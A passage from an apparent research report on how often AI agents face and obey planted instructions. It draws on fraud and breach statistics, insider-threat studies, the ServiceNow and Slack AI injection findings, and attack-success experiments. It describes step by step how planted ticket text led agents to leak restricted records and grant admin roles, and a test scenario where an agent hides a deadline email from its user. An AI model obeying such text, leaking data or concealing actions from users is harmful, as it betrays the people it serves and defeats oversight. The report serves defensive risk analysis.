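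Agents now do so much work that many attacks could go unreported. Atlassian counts more than five million tool calls every working day through its MCP connection alone. If one call in a million fetched a planted instruction, agents would meet about five a day, or some 1,250 a year. If one in 20 of those worked, there would be about 60 successful attacks a year on Atlassian's customers. Both rates are invented and the true ones could be far lower, but case reports can't rule out rates this high.

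Some of the imbalance reflects successful disclosure. Aim Labs, Noma and Cato reported their findings before criminals were known to be using them, and the vendors closed those routes before publication. Without the demonstrations, there might have been more thefts. Disclosure works best for products that a vendor can patch centrally, and less well for the many agents that companies configure themselves.

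The lack of known victims is some evidence that payment theft by injection was not common by December 2026. Missing money shows up in a company's accounts, and a business that has lost $88,000 to a false invoice will usually investigate. If criminals were regularly using planted text to make agents send payments, some of those investigations would probably have reached the courts, insurers or the press by then. The lack of known victims is much weaker evidence that nobody has been reading other customers' records through a support agent, because copying data leaves the original in place.

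## Fraud and breach statistics on impostors and compromised partners

Criminals have used email to redirect company payments for more than a decade, and thousands of victims report this fraud every year. Some of the criminals write from a real supplier's mailbox, so these cases are the closest evidence on compromised partners.

### Three ways to pose as a supplier

Business email compromise (BEC) usually targets the people who pay an organisation's bills, according to the Better Business Bureau, an American consumer organisation. *Business Email Compromise*, advice for victims from the local government of Prince George's County, lists the common forms. A vendor seems to ask for payment into a new bank account, a chief executive seems to demand an urgent transfer, or an employee seems to ask for their salary to go elsewhere.

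Suppose a building firm owes its steel supplier $120,000. A criminal who wants that payment can send an email with the supplier's real address in the "From" line, which is just text that anyone can write. This is called spoofing. The building firm's mail server can reject the message if it came from a server the supplier hasn't authorised, but only if the supplier has set up the necessary records. Replies also go to the real supplier unless the criminal adds a different reply address.

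The criminal can instead register a lookalike domain, a web address that differs from the supplier's by a letter or two. Email from it passes the server's check because the criminal owns the domain, and replies go to the criminal. But a program that compares the sender with a list of known suppliers will detect the difference, which a busy clerk might miss.

A hijacked mailbox is much harder to detect:

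1. The criminal gets the password of someone in the supplier's accounts department, often by phishing, and logs in.
2. The criminal reads old messages to learn who approves payments, how much the building firm owes and how the two firms write to each other.
3. When a real invoice is due, the criminal replies in the existing thread, from the supplier's real address, and says that the supplier has changed banks.
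4. A clerk at the building firm updates the bank details and pays.
5. The money reaches an account that the criminal controls, or one whose owner passes it on. The fraud may come to light only when the supplier asks why nobody has paid.

Criminals who forge a supplier's address or register a lookalike domain are strangers. The supplier is a compromised partner only if a criminal gets into its mailbox. That criminal has a real chain of earlier replies to use, while the fraudsters behind the October invoice scam that Sublime observed had to invent one.

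### What the FBI counts

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* summarises complaints to the Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), the bureau's website for reporting online crime. Victims reported losing $3.047 billion to business email compromise (BEC) in 2025, more than to any other crime except investment fraud. BEC accounted for 2.5 percent of complaints but almost 15 percent of reported losses.

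| Year | BEC complaints | Reported losses | Average per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 21,489 | $2.947 billion | $137,000 |
| 2024 | 21,442 | $2.770 billion | $129,000 |
| 2025 | 24,768 | $3.047 billion | $123,000 |

The average is a poor guide to what a typical company loses, because a few very large frauds raise it. One city government in Oregon reported a loss of more than $6 million. The figures also include private individuals, such as people buying a house. People aged 60 or over filed 4,566 of the BEC complaints, with losses of $568 million, though some of them were reporting for a business.

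These totals cover spoofed addresses, lookalike domains and hijacked mailboxes together. The FBI also counts frauds that use compromised phone numbers or virtual meetings. The $3 billion therefore includes more than losses through compromised partners, which may be far lower.

About $30 million of the losses come from 135 complaints tagged "AI related", which means only that the complaint refers to AI. In the FBI's examples, criminals deceive people by using chatbots to write emails in an executive's style or cloned voices to request a transfer. The tag doesn't show whether anyone attacked a victim's own agent. The figure also surely undercounts AI-assisted fraud, since a clerk can rarely tell whether a language model wrote an email. For investment scams, the FBI believes many victims don't realise how far AI was involved.

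Anyone can file a complaint. Analysts assign each one a single crime type and adjust the loss where appropriate. A complaint about a phishing email that led to a stolen mailbox and then a false invoice could therefore be counted under BEC or under phishing, which had 191,561 complaints. Some people file twice, and the FBI removes duplicate losses as far as it can.

The larger problem is fraud that nobody reports. In *Business Email Compromise Contributes To Large Scale Business Losses Nationwide*, the FBI asks victims to file a complaint whatever the amount, presumably because many don't bother over small sums. Some companies would rather absorb a loss than admit it. Victims outside the United States have less reason to use an American website, though people in more than 200 countries did so in 2025. A company that spots a false invoice and deletes it has no loss to report. The FBI figures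 therefore can't give an attempt rate for BEC, let alone for injection.

### How much of the money comes back

The FBI runs a recovery team that asks banks to freeze stolen funds before the thief can move them. In 2025 it acted in 3,900 cases involving $1.164 billion in attempted theft and got $679 million (58 percent) frozen. BEC used to make up most of these cases, but the share from fake technical support and bank account takeovers grew in 2025.

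The 58 percent figure probably overstates a company's chance of getting its money back. The team acts only when a complaint includes enough detail about the transfer and FBI criteria allow it, and these are probably the cases with the best prospects. Frozen money also still has to be returned to its owner. The amount frozen equals about 3 percent of the $20.9 billion in losses that victims reported to IC3 for all crimes.

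Two linked cases from 2025 show how criminals can move stolen money through another victim's account. In March, an elderly buyer in Missouri received a fraudulent email that appeared to come from the title company handling a property purchase, and sent more than $1.3 million as instructed. The recovery team had the receiving account frozen and found money from other victims in it. The account's owner had been tricked by a different scam into forwarding $1 million to Hong Kong. In April, the Oregon city's $6 million went to the same account. Because of the earlier freeze, the receiving bank warned the sending bank, which recalled the transfer.

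The account's owner was in effect an unwitting money mule. An attacker who hijacks an accounts-payable agent needs mules just as much as one who deceives a clerk, so prompt injection might get more false payments approved without making the money easier to keep.

### What Verizon means by a third party

Unlike the FBI's BEC figures, which measure money, breach reports measure stolen data. The *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, an annual study by the American telecoms company Verizon, covers more than 31,000 security incidents in 145 countries from 1 November 2024 to 31 October 2025. More than 22,000 were confirmed breaches, in which data reached someone who had no right to it. Almost a hundred organisations contribute cases, including police forces, forensic investigators and insurers.

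This definition leaves out some of the frauds the FBI counts. A clerk who pays a false invoice because of a spoofed email may have disclosed no data, in which case the fraud is an incident but not a breach. If the criminal has hijacked the supplier's mailbox, there is a breach, but its victim is the supplier, not the company that lost the money.

Third parties played a part in 48 percent of the breaches, compared with 30 percent in the previous edition, an increase of 60 percent. It would be easy to conclude that nearly half of breaches now come through hijacked partners, but Verizon's category is much broader than that. TechTarget's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* explains that it includes:

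- flaws in a vendor's product that the company itself runs
- break-ins at a vendor that stores the company's data
- break-ins at a vendor whose systems connect to the company's, which let the intruder move from one to the other.

An intruder who exploits an unpatched flaw in a company's firewall would fit the first description, even though the attack involves no partner's account. A thief who sends invoices from a supplier's mailbox fits the last description best, but still poorly, because the thief may never enter the customer's systems. A company therefore can't use the 48 percent to estimate how often criminals take over its suppliers' accounts.

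The increase is also hard to interpret. For this edition, Verizon collected more data in bulk from large public extortion and espionage campaigns and from ransomware gangs, and a single break-in at a popular vendor can add hundreds of victims to such data. Software flaws were the first way in for 31 percent of breaches, up from 20 percent, and some of those flaws will have raised the third-party figure. The third-party share ranges from 32 percent in healthcare to 68 percent in retail, according to Verizon's *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026), which warns that different reporting rules can affect such comparisons.

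Verizon's figures on phishing and pretexting are closer to BEC. Phishing was the first way in for 16 percent of breaches and pretexting for 6 percent. In phishing, the criminal sends a message and waits for the victim to act on it, while in pretexting the criminal takes part in the conversation, by phone or email, and answers the victim's questions. For example, a thief in a supplier's mailbox who replies to a clerk's questions about the new bank account is pretexting. Verizon separates the two because they need different defences, and training people to distrust outside senders does little when they know the sender.

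Partners' accounts are also often poorly protected. Verizon found that only 23 percent of third-party organisations had fully fixed missing or weak multifactor authentication (a second login step after the password) on their cloud accounts. Fixing half of the weak passwords and excessive permissions took almost eight months. A company that treats a supplier's address as proof of identity relies on the security of these accounts.

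### Salesloft Drift

Salesloft Drift is an AI chat agent for sales teams. Many companies had connected it to their customer records in Salesforce with OAuth tokens, digital keys that let one program use another. Anyone with a token can use it without a password or a second login step (Rapid7, *Safeguarding Salesforce*, 2025).

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how a group of thieves used stolen Drift tokens to take data from companies' Salesforce systems between 8 and 18 August 2025. The thieves counted the accounts, users, sales opportunities and support cases in a company's system, then exported large volumes of data. They searched it for passwords and for keys to other cloud services, which could give them further access to each company. They deleted their query jobs afterwards, but the logs survived. Salesloft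 and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's tokens on 20 August.

On 28 August, Google's investigators confirmed that the thieves had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection, and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of accounts. Google then advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift as compromised, although Salesloft had earlier said that those who didn't connect Drift to Salesforce were safe. Larsen told CyberScoop that more than 700 organisations were potentially affected.

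One such theft can noticeably change a breach statistic. Forty-eight percent of 22,000 breaches is about 10,500, so if all 700 organisations lost data and Verizon counted each separately, the Drift theft would account for about one in 15 of the year's third-party breaches. Munera (2026), in *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, notes that the case combines two of Verizon's types, since the thieves abused a connected vendor's access to reach data that another vendor stored.

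The published accounts describe no injection. The thieves stole the agent's credentials, so they had no need to instruct it. The case shows how useful an agent's permissions can be to a criminal and how many companies a single supplier can expose. The email access is especially relevant to BEC, because anyone who can read a company's mail can learn which invoices are due and who expects them. Google reported only that the thieves read mail, and there is no sign that they sent any.

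### What carries over from BEC to agents

Many criminals already make a living by getting companies to pay the wrong account. They have the same motive to target an accounts-payable agent, because it can make the same payments. They also have the necessary skills and bank accounts, so they would start better prepared than most other attackers on agents.

Trust in an existing thread also carries over to agents and may be stronger, because the agent reads the false message alongside months of genuine ones in the same style. Ye and colleagues found that models judge where text comes from partly by how it sounds, and a criminal who has read the supplier's old messages can imitate them. The study didn't test suppliers' emails, so applying its finding here is an extrapolation.

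Payment-change fraud carries over best to AI agents because handling such requests is part of their ordinary work. A polite note about a new bank account looks like hundreds of others the agent has to process, while a hidden paragraph asking for a customer database looks odd to anyone who finds it. The criminal doesn't need to address the message to an agent or even know that one will read it.

This makes the FBI's categories less useful as agents take over from clerks. A company whose agent paid a false invoice would probably report BEC, and the complaint would be counted with those in which a clerk paid. Even the "AI related" tag would not separate it from cases involving cloned voices or emails written by chatbots. If agents had handled 1% of the BEC cases in 2025, that would have been about 250 cases, with about $30 million in losses at the average loss per case, and the annual report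 would not show them separately.

### Where an agent differs from a clerk

A clerk who receives five strange requests from one supplier will become suspicious and may phone someone, but an agent that handles each message separately may have no memory of the first four. If each attempt independently has a 2 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 50 works is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 percent.

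Real attempts are not independent, however. If the agent refuses one wording, it will probably refuse a similar one, so 50 variations may be equivalent to only a few independent attempts. Software can count the failures even if the model keeps no record of them. But a criminal who can buy the same agent can practise on a private copy first, which leaves no trace at the target.

Probing an agent with repeated messages suits strangers and customers better than a thief who has hijacked a supplier's mailbox. Each message gives the supplier another chance to notice it in the sent mail, and the thief may lose the account before the invoice is due. The thief would do better to send one careful message, as criminals already do in business email compromise (BEC).

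Social cues can help or hinder fraud. BEC depends heavily on pressure, such as a chief executive's demand for a transfer within the hour. A clerk may pay because refusing feels risky, but an agent has no job to lose. If ordinary software prevents the agent from changing bank details without an outside check, pleading with it won't get the change through, whereas a clerk might make an exception. The FBI advises companies to phone the requester and consider requiring two people to approve a transfer.

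But a clerk may notice things that an agent doesn't, such as a message from a supplier's accountant who said last week that she would be on holiday, or sudden formality from a usually chatty contact. An agent has only the information its tools return. It may also be less immune to pressure than it seems, since OpenAI reports that the most effective real injections resemble social engineering. It is therefore unclear whether an agent is easier or harder to deceive than a clerk, and the fraud figures can't be used to compare them because they cover only people.

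The clearest difference is in data theft. The FBI's *Business Email Compromise* notes that some BEC criminals ask for personal information instead of a transfer. A clerk who falls for this has to find and attach the files, which gives the clerk time to question the request. An agent can search a whole mailbox and send the results in one run. Nobody can recall a copied customer list, whereas a bank can sometimes freeze a payment. The average BEC loss of $123,000 is therefore a poor guide to what a compromised partner could cost a company whose agent can read its records as well as pay its bills.

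Speed also affects recovery. In August 2025, home buyers sent more than $449,000 to a criminal impersonating their lawyers, and the recovery team secured the full amount with a hold because it was still in the receiving account. If an agent pays on a Friday night and nobody reviews the payment until the supplier complains, the money will probably have left the receiving account.

### Do criminals need injection if people still pay?

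A sceptic could use the same statistics to argue that criminals have little reason to attack agents. Deceiving people brought in at least $3 billion in 2025, and injected instructions fail whenever the target has no agent. Proofpoint gave much the same explanation for the lack of regular injection attacks.

Evidence on how criminals use AI supports the same conclusion. Munera summarises an analysis by Verizon and the AI company Anthropic of 793 people and groups whom Anthropic had sanctioned for misusing its Claude models. Most wanted help using well-known techniques faster. Less than 2.5 percent of the observations involved a technique with at most one known example in existing malware. The sample includes only those whom Anthropic caught, and it covers criminals' use of AI as a tool, so it is indirect evidence about attacks on companies' agents.

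The objection is convincing for criminals who would have to give up a working fraud to try injection, but weaker for those who can combine the two, as the senders of the October invoice scam did. If an agent ignored their hidden text, they might still deceive the financial controller.

It also assumes that a person will keep reading the emails. Once an agent handles bank-detail changes, criminals' usual emails may fail, which would give them a reason to find wording that works on the agent. The success of BEC is therefore a good reason to expect few purpose-built injections while clerks approve payments, but this reasoning doesn't apply to a company that has already replaced its clerks with an agent.

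Criminals who can steal an agent's token don't need planted instructions to steal data. In the Drift breach, thieves reached hundreds of companies' records without persuading any customer's employee or agent to do anything. But most people can't steal a token, and a customer who wants to see another customer's records may have no way to try except through a support ticket.

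## Insider-threat research on employees and contractors

An employee who wants a customer list can often just copy it, so insiders have less need to plant instructions than a customer who can only file a ticket. But insiders are better placed to plant them, since they know which agents read which records and can write in places outsiders can't reach. Research on dishonest employees began long before companies had AI agents, and it gives some idea of how common such people are and how they prefer to operate.

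### Malicious, careless and deceived insiders

A malicious insider deliberately uses legitimate access to do harm or make an illicit gain. A careless insider makes a mistake or ignores a rule without meaning harm, such as emailing a file to the wrong person. A deceived insider is tricked into doing what a criminal wants, such as paying a false invoice. Only malicious insiders are attackers in the sense used here, but careless and deceived insiders can still carry planted text into the company, like the salesperson who saved a stranger's market report to a shared folder.

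Researchers disagree about who counts as an insider. Carnegie Mellon University's guide to managing insider risk (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) includes anyone who has or had authorised access. Verizon's annual breach study, the *2026 DBIR* (2026), treats former employees as outsiders. Ponemon's *Lessons Learned from the 2026 Global Cost of Insider Risks* (2026) includes outsiders who log in with an employee's stolen password.

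Some security companies describe the AI agent itself as an insider risk because it has a login and permissions, much as an employee does. DTEX, which sells software for monitoring employees, gives the hypothetical example of a recruitment agent that reads a LinkedIn profile containing a hidden instruction and emails the server's password file to the instruction's author. DTEX calls this a "rogue AI agent". The attacker in this example is an outsider with a LinkedIn account, so a company that records the case as an insider incident will wrongly look for the culprit among its own staff. It may still be sensible to monitor an agent as closely as an employee.

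### How often insiders cause breaches

Verizon's "privilege misuse" category covers people who deliberately use their access in ways their employer forbids. It made up 3 percent of breaches in the 2026 edition, down from 7 percent and 8 percent in the previous two, according to Verizon's summary. Verizon attributes some of the decline to changes in which organisations contribute data and how well they detect insiders. The new edition also contains more bulk data on outside gangs, which would lower the insiders' share even if their behaviour had not changed.

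Most of this misuse isn't malicious. In 60 percent of cases the motive was convenience, as when someone emails company files to a personal account to work from home. Money was a motive in 33 percent, and grudges and espionage were each a motive in 4 percent. If these proportions hold for all 766 misuse breaches, about 300 had a motive other than convenience, which is between 1 and 2 percent of the breaches Verizon examined.

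Verizon's figure for internal actors is much larger, at 12 percent of breaches (down from 18 percent a year earlier), because it includes honest mistakes, such as sending data to the wrong person, leaving databases open to the internet or losing devices. The 1,750 breaches caused by such errors and the 766 misuse cases together make up about 11 percent of all breaches, nearly the whole internal figure.

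The internal share also varies widely by industry. It is 44 percent in public administration, 22 percent in education, 5 percent in manufacturing and 1 percent in retail. Public bodies send a lot of correspondence, and some of it reaches the wrong people, so these differences are a poor measure of how honest staff are. Deliberate misuse is still among the three most common kinds of breach in public bodies.

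The most widely quoted cost figures come from Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks*, a survey of 8,750 IT and security staff at 354 organisations. The average organisation spent $19.5 million a year on insider incidents. Negligence caused 53 percent of the incidents, malicious insiders 27 percent, and outsiders using stolen credentials 20 percent.

Ponemon's survey provides a lot of evidence on what insider incidents cost, but it can't show how common they are, because every organisation in it had already had a serious one. DTEX, which sells products for insider-risk programmes, sponsored the survey. The web page for the full version, Ponemon Institute's *2026 Cost of Insider Risks Global Report* (2026), advertises average savings of $8.2 million for companies with such a programme. DTEX's commercial interest doesn't make the numbers wrong, but companies that run these programmes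 probably differ from the rest in other ways too, so the programmes may not account for all of the savings.

Gardner and colleagues cite another figure, from a 2017 survey of American organisations whose respondents knew or suspected that insiders were behind 20 percent of electronic crimes. Articles on insider risk can easily confuse these percentages, which are shares of different things.

| Figure | Share of what | What it includes |
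|---|---|---|
| 3% (Verizon) | All confirmed breaches | Deliberate misuse, mostly for convenience |
| 12% (Verizon) | All confirmed breaches | Deliberate misuse and honest mistakes |
| 20% (2017 survey) | Electronic crimes | Crimes that respondents blamed on insiders, with or without proof |
| 27% (Ponemon Institute) | Insider incidents at organisations that had a serious one | Malicious insiders only |

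None of these sources counts injections separately. An employee who planted text in a colleague's ticket would probably appear under misuse if the company identified the author, and otherwise might not appear at all.

### What known saboteurs had in common

CERT, a security group at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, has studied insiders since 2001 and has collected more than 3,000 incidents in which a court convicted the perpetrator or found them liable. The institute concludes from this work that most employees don't join a company intending to harm it. Typically, an employee goes through a series of stressful events and begins to behave in worrying ways, and the employer responds badly. That employee may also become an easy target for criminals who want inside help.

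PropertyCasualty360 (2005) reported on an early study of 49 cases of computer sabotage. A bad experience at work triggered most of the cases, and 80 percent of the saboteurs had behaved unusually beforehand. Most were disgruntled former employees, and only 43 percent still had authorised access when they attacked.

The 80 percent figure is less useful for spotting saboteurs than it sounds. Suppose five people in a company of 10,000 are planning sabotage, and four of them behave oddly. If 5 percent of their colleagues also behave oddly at some point, that adds about 500 innocent people, and fewer than one in 100 of those behaving oddly is a saboteur. CERT's cases all involve people who did something wrong, so we can't tell from them how many others had the same grievances and did nothing.

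Court cases are also an unusual sample. Carnegie Mellon University's *Malicious Insiders by Motive, Collusion, Recruitment, and Disgruntlement* (2017) leaves out cases that were dismissed or settled, and draws mostly on American federal criminal courts. Many employers never go to court. In one case from U.S. Secret Service and CERT's *Insider Threat Study*, investigators established that a disgruntled city employee had deleted files the day before a new finance director started. Nobody brought charges, and the city let the employee resign.

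The finding about former employees matters most for injection. Dawn Cappelli, who worked on the sabotage study, warned that some companies carefully close a departing employee's accounts but overlook one gap. An agent that reads incoming email could be such a gap, since closing former employees' accounts doesn't stop them from emailing the company. A former accounts clerk might know what the agent does with an invoice and how a genuine approval looks. Under this report's classification, the clerk is a stranger because they no longer have access, but they know more about the company than most strangers do.

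### What injection offers someone who already has access

The most obvious reason for an employee to plant instructions is to get data they can't open themselves. A system administrator can probably read the salary file already and gains little from tricking an agent into fetching it, whereas a junior support worker might have no other way to see it. Ordinary users were responsible for 54 percent of the misuse breaches in which Verizon knew the person's role, though it knew the role in only 89 cases. People with little access are therefore well represented in misuse breaches, and they have the most to gain from using someone else's access.

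Injection can also make an action appear to be someone else's. In the earlier example, Bob's email got Alice's assistant to send him the contents of her documents. The email still showed Bob as its author, so a shared document with many editors would hide the attacker better.

Some employees might plant instructions to influence a decision rather than to steal data. Suppose a manager uses an agent to summarise 40 self-assessments and suggest ratings. An employee could add a line addressed to the agent, much as the job candidate did in David C's CV example. The same could work on an agent that approves expenses, timesheets or purchase requests. As with the CV, no data leaves the company, so a filter that looks for stolen data would not detect the attempt. The employee would find it hard to justify a line in invisible type, but a visible sentence written to impress the agent could pass for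 ordinary self-promotion.

Planted text can also take effect after its author has gone, though conventional sabotage can do that more reliably. DTEX's *i³ Threat Advisory* describes an engineer who expected to be laid off and used an AI chat tool to help write a destructive script that would run when the company closed the engineer's account. The engineer took the credentials it needed from a security test report obtained by deception. Someone with those skills had little reason to rely on an agent reading and following instructions left in a document.

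### A colleague's ticket in ServiceNow

The clearest demonstration of an insider's route involves ServiceNow, whose software many companies use to run their internal help desks. Its Now Assist agents can hand work to one another. By default, agents that a company makes available in the same chat channel join one team, often without the administrator realising it. In 2025 Aaron Costello, then chief of security research at the security company AppOmni, showed how a user with few permissions could exploit this:

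1. The user can create tickets but can't read other people's. The user files a ticket whose description contains instructions for any agent that reads it.
2. An administrator later uses an agent to categorise the ticket. This agent only reads tickets and sorts them, so it looks harmless.
3. The agent takes the description for part of its job. The instructions ask for text from a restricted ticket and suggest finding another agent if necessary, so the platform looks for one with the right tools.
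4. An agent that manages records opens the restricted ticket. It has the administrator's permissions, because the administrator started the conversation.
5. It copies the restricted text into the user's own ticket, where the user can read it.

ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. In further tests, Costello got agents to give a user the administrator role and to email the contents of records outside the company.

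The route resembles the Supabase demonstration, where a customer's ticket led an agent to private records. The instructions here named one particular ticket. Anyone could guess a ticket number, but an employee is more likely than a customer to know which ticket is worth reading.

The attack is harder to investigate because the agent overwrote the instructions when it put the stolen text in the ticket's description field. Someone who opened the ticket afterwards would find the restricted data but not the instructions, unless the system kept earlier versions.

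ServiceNow told Costello that its agents were behaving as intended, and it clarified its documentation. Customers therefore have to fix the problem in their own settings. Costello found that the attack works only if the agents' tools run without supervision, so requiring a person to approve each change would have given the administrator a chance to stop it. He also recommends putting powerful agents in a separate team from those that only read tickets. AppOmni sells a product that monitors ServiceNow agents, so it has a commercial interest in the finding, but ServiceNow's confirmation makes the basic behaviour hard to dispute.

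The person who files the ticket is a more important insider than the agent, though in AppOmni's test that person was a researcher. TechRadar covered this work under the headline *Second-order prompt injection can turn AI into a malicious insider*, which describes the agent as the insider.

In August 2024, PromptArmor reported an older version of the same problem in Slack AI, an assistant for the workplace chat service Slack. A member of a company's workspace could post instructions in a public channel that nobody else had joined. If a colleague then asked Slack AI for a password or key stored in a private channel, the assistant might retrieve both messages and answer with a link. Clicking the link would send the secret to the person who had posted the instructions. Slack fixed the flaw and said it had no evidence that anyone had used it to reach customers' data. The case is now mainly of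 historical interest, but it shows that researchers were treating colleagues as possible attackers more than a year before the ServiceNow finding.

### Bribed support staff at Coinbase

Outsiders who want an insider's access can pay for it. Coinbase (2025), a large cryptocurrency exchange, reported in a filing to American regulators that someone had paid several support workers outside the United States to collect customer data from systems they used for their jobs. The data included names, addresses, images of identity documents and account balances, but no passwords. On 11 May 2025 Coinbase received a demand for money in return for keeping the data private, and it refused to pay.

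*Suspect in Coinbase hack kept data for more than 10,000 customers* (Weiss, 2025) describes allegations from a lawsuit against TaskUs, the outsourcing company that employed some of these workers in India. According to the complaint, one employee photographed customers' accounts with her phone, sometimes 200 in a day, and the thieves paid $200 a picture. The complaint also alleges that she and an accomplice recruited colleagues and that some managers took part. TaskUs disputes this account and says it found only two employees who stole customer data. Criminals used the data to impersonate Coinbase staff and trick customers into handing over cryptocurrency.

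CryptoSlate's *Coinbase claims arrest in the $355 million insider extortion scheme* reports that the theft affected 69,461 people and had cost Coinbase $355 million by the third quarter of 2025. That is about $5,100 per person. If the alleged price is right, the thieves paid a small fraction of that for each account.

No one in this case is known to have planted text for an AI agent. The support workers could already open the records, and a phone camera was enough to copy them. But someone who can bribe a worker to take thousands of photographs could also bribe one to paste a paragraph into a ticket or an internal help article. The worker would need no technical skill because the criminals could write the text.

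Coinbase detected through its monitoring that these workers were opening records without a business reason, and dismissed them before the ransom demand arrived. A worker who planted instructions for an AI agent to open the records might avoid that alarm, because the worker's own activity would look normal. The agent's activity might still look odd, because one paragraph of instructions could lead it to open thousands of records in minutes. The planted text would also be written evidence of the worker's involvement, while a photograph taken on a private phone leaves no such evidence on the company's systems.

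A company could respond to bribery by replacing its support contractors with an AI agent, which can't be bribed with money. But the agent would read customers' tickets and be able to open their records, so criminals who used to need a corruptible employee could try sending it instructions in a ticket.

Bribed contractors may also be missing from the statistics on insiders. Verizon counts independent contractors as internal but outsourced IT support as a "partner", so staff at a firm like TaskUs might not appear in the 12 percent. Insiders could also be recruited through blackmail rather than payment. Verizon cites data from almost 270,000 work computers, on which about one employee in 500 had viewed highly compromising material, such as extremist content, and warns that these employees could be open to blackmail. The data doesn't show how many have been blackmailed.

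### Grave attackers, but perhaps unlikely ones

Insiders know things a stranger has to guess, such as project names and how a normal approval is worded. Their text arrives through channels that many companies treat as trusted. They can also test planted instructions on the company's agent, because asking it to summarise a document looks like ordinary work. An employee's failed attempts would be hard to tell from those of someone learning to use the software, whereas a stranger's might attract attention.

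The evidence on whether insiders do more damage than outsiders is mixed. In the 2017 survey cited by Gardner and colleagues, only 30 percent of respondents thought that insider attacks caused more severe damage. Ponemon Institute puts the average cost of a malicious insider incident at $742,125, slightly less than the $747,107 for a negligent one, and the average for credential theft at $842,462. These averages hide extreme cases that a company planning for insiders has to worry about, such as the Coinbase theft, which cost nearly 500 times the average malicious incident.

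Insiders can be expected to plant few injections, mainly because they are easy to identify and have simpler ways to get what they want. An employee who gets caught can lose their job, their reputation and possibly their freedom. Suppose someone who earns $60,000 a year has a 10 percent chance of being caught and would then lose a year's pay. The expected loss is $6,000, so planting an instruction to win a $2,000 bonus makes no sense even if it always works. People who are about to resign have less to lose, and people who don't expect anyone to check will think they are unlikely to be caught. The saboteurs CERT studied often acted out of anger, and this kind of calculation would have done little to deter them.

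The argument that insiders have simpler means than planting instructions is strong for the thefts they usually commit. Verizon finds that financially motivated insiders often take data to a new employer or to start a competing business, which usually means taking data they already work with. The argument is much weaker for employees who lack access to what they want. It hardly applies to those who want a better rating or an approval, because an agent now makes or influences a decision they could previously sway only by persuading a manager. I expect this last group to make the most attempts, because the text is easy to write and an employee can deny that it was meant as an instruction.

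None of the cases described so far is a confirmed injection by a malicious employee or contractor. The ServiceNow and Slack findings came from researchers, and the Coinbase workers copied what was on their screens. The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that such injections don't happen. The organisations in Ponemon's survey averaged 6.3 malicious insider incidents a year. If one in 100 of these involved planted text, a typical organisation would see a case about once in 16 years, while the 354 organisations together would see about 22 a year. Employers could deal with every one of them through a dismissal or a quiet resignation, as the city did with its saboteur, without the public hearing about it.

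## Experiments on how often agents obey planted instructions

Case reports and crime statistics leave out most failed attempts, so they can't show how often an agent obeys planted text. To measure that, researchers plant the text themselves and record what the agent does each time. The rates they published in 2026 range from zero to more than 90 percent. Agents differ, but much of that spread comes from how researchers choose the attacks and count the results.

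### What a success rate counts

An attack success rate is the share of attempts in a test in which the agent carries out the planted instruction. The rate depends on what counts as an attempt. In the public competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe, participants could try a text on an agent and see the response before deciding whether to submit it for judging. They made 271,588 attempts and submitted 67,634, of which 8,648 succeeded. Successes were 3.2 percent of attempts and 12.8 percent of submissions. Dziemian and colleagues report the share of attempts, which is the more cautious choice.

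Researchers also have to decide what counts as a successful attack. In most of the competition's scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a particular harmful action and then gave the user a final answer with no sign of it. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16 percent of attempts and met the other conditions in about 53 percent of those, so its published rate is 8.5 percent. The 16 percent is probably more relevant to a company worried about harm such as a leaked customer list.

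The choice of attacks can greatly change an agent's measured attack success rate. Choi and colleagues tested an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with 935 planted instructions and 108 pieces of false data made to look like trusted facts. The instructions worked 0.2 percent of the time and the false data 49.1 percent. Pooling the two sets would give a success rate of about 5 percent.

That contrast probably exaggerates the difference between the two techniques. The 935 instructions came from AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated office, banking, travel and chat tasks published in 2024, so developers have had time to prepare their models for attacks like these. The 108 pieces of false data were new. Some of the false data also led only to a wrong answer, such as a total that included an invented transaction. Even so, if a company tests its agent only with well-known instructions, the agent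 could obey almost none of them and still be easy to deceive.

### Repeated attempts

Attackers can often try more than once. If each attempt has a 2 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds is about 33 percent (1 − 0.98²⁰). If each attempt has a 0.5 percent chance, it is about 10 percent.

Attempts are independent only if knowing that one failed doesn't change the odds that the next will succeed. Imagine two agents, each tested with the same 100 planted texts. The first has a 2 percent chance of obeying any text on each attempt. The second always obeys two of the texts and never obeys the other 98. Both average 2 percent, but an attacker who picks one of the texts at random and sends it 20 times has a 33 percent chance of succeeding at least once against the first agent and only a 2 percent chance against the second.

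Real agents fall between these two. VentureBeat reports Anthropic's own figures for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. When the model operated a graphical interface without added safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attempts was 78.6 percent. If each attempt had independently had a 17.8 percent chance, the figure would have reached 98 percent after 20 attempts, so some attacks must have been much less likely to work than others. In a restricted coding environment, none of 200 attempts worked, which is a good result, although 200 independent failures would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1.5 percent.

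Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. Someone who sees how the agent responds can rewrite the text, which may give the next attempt a better chance. Competition participants got this feedback within moments. A stranger who emails a company usually hears nothing back, whether the agent ignored the text or hasn't run yet.

### A public competition with 464 attackers

Gray Swan AI, a company that tests the security of AI systems, held the competition. It designed 41 scenarios with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and with OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon and Meta. Over three weeks, 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking 13 models. In 18 scenarios the agent used tools such as a mailbox or an online shop, in 15 it worked on code, and in 8 it operated a graphical interface through screenshots and clicks. The published rates leave out four scenarios from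 a trial round.

In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The participant's text, placed in a marketing email in the inbox, must make the assistant mark a message about an important deadline as read and omit it from the summary. If the attack works, the user sees an ordinary summary and misses the deadline. Dziemian and colleagues required concealment because users tend to read only the final answer. Most agents keep a log of their actions, but few people would check a long one.

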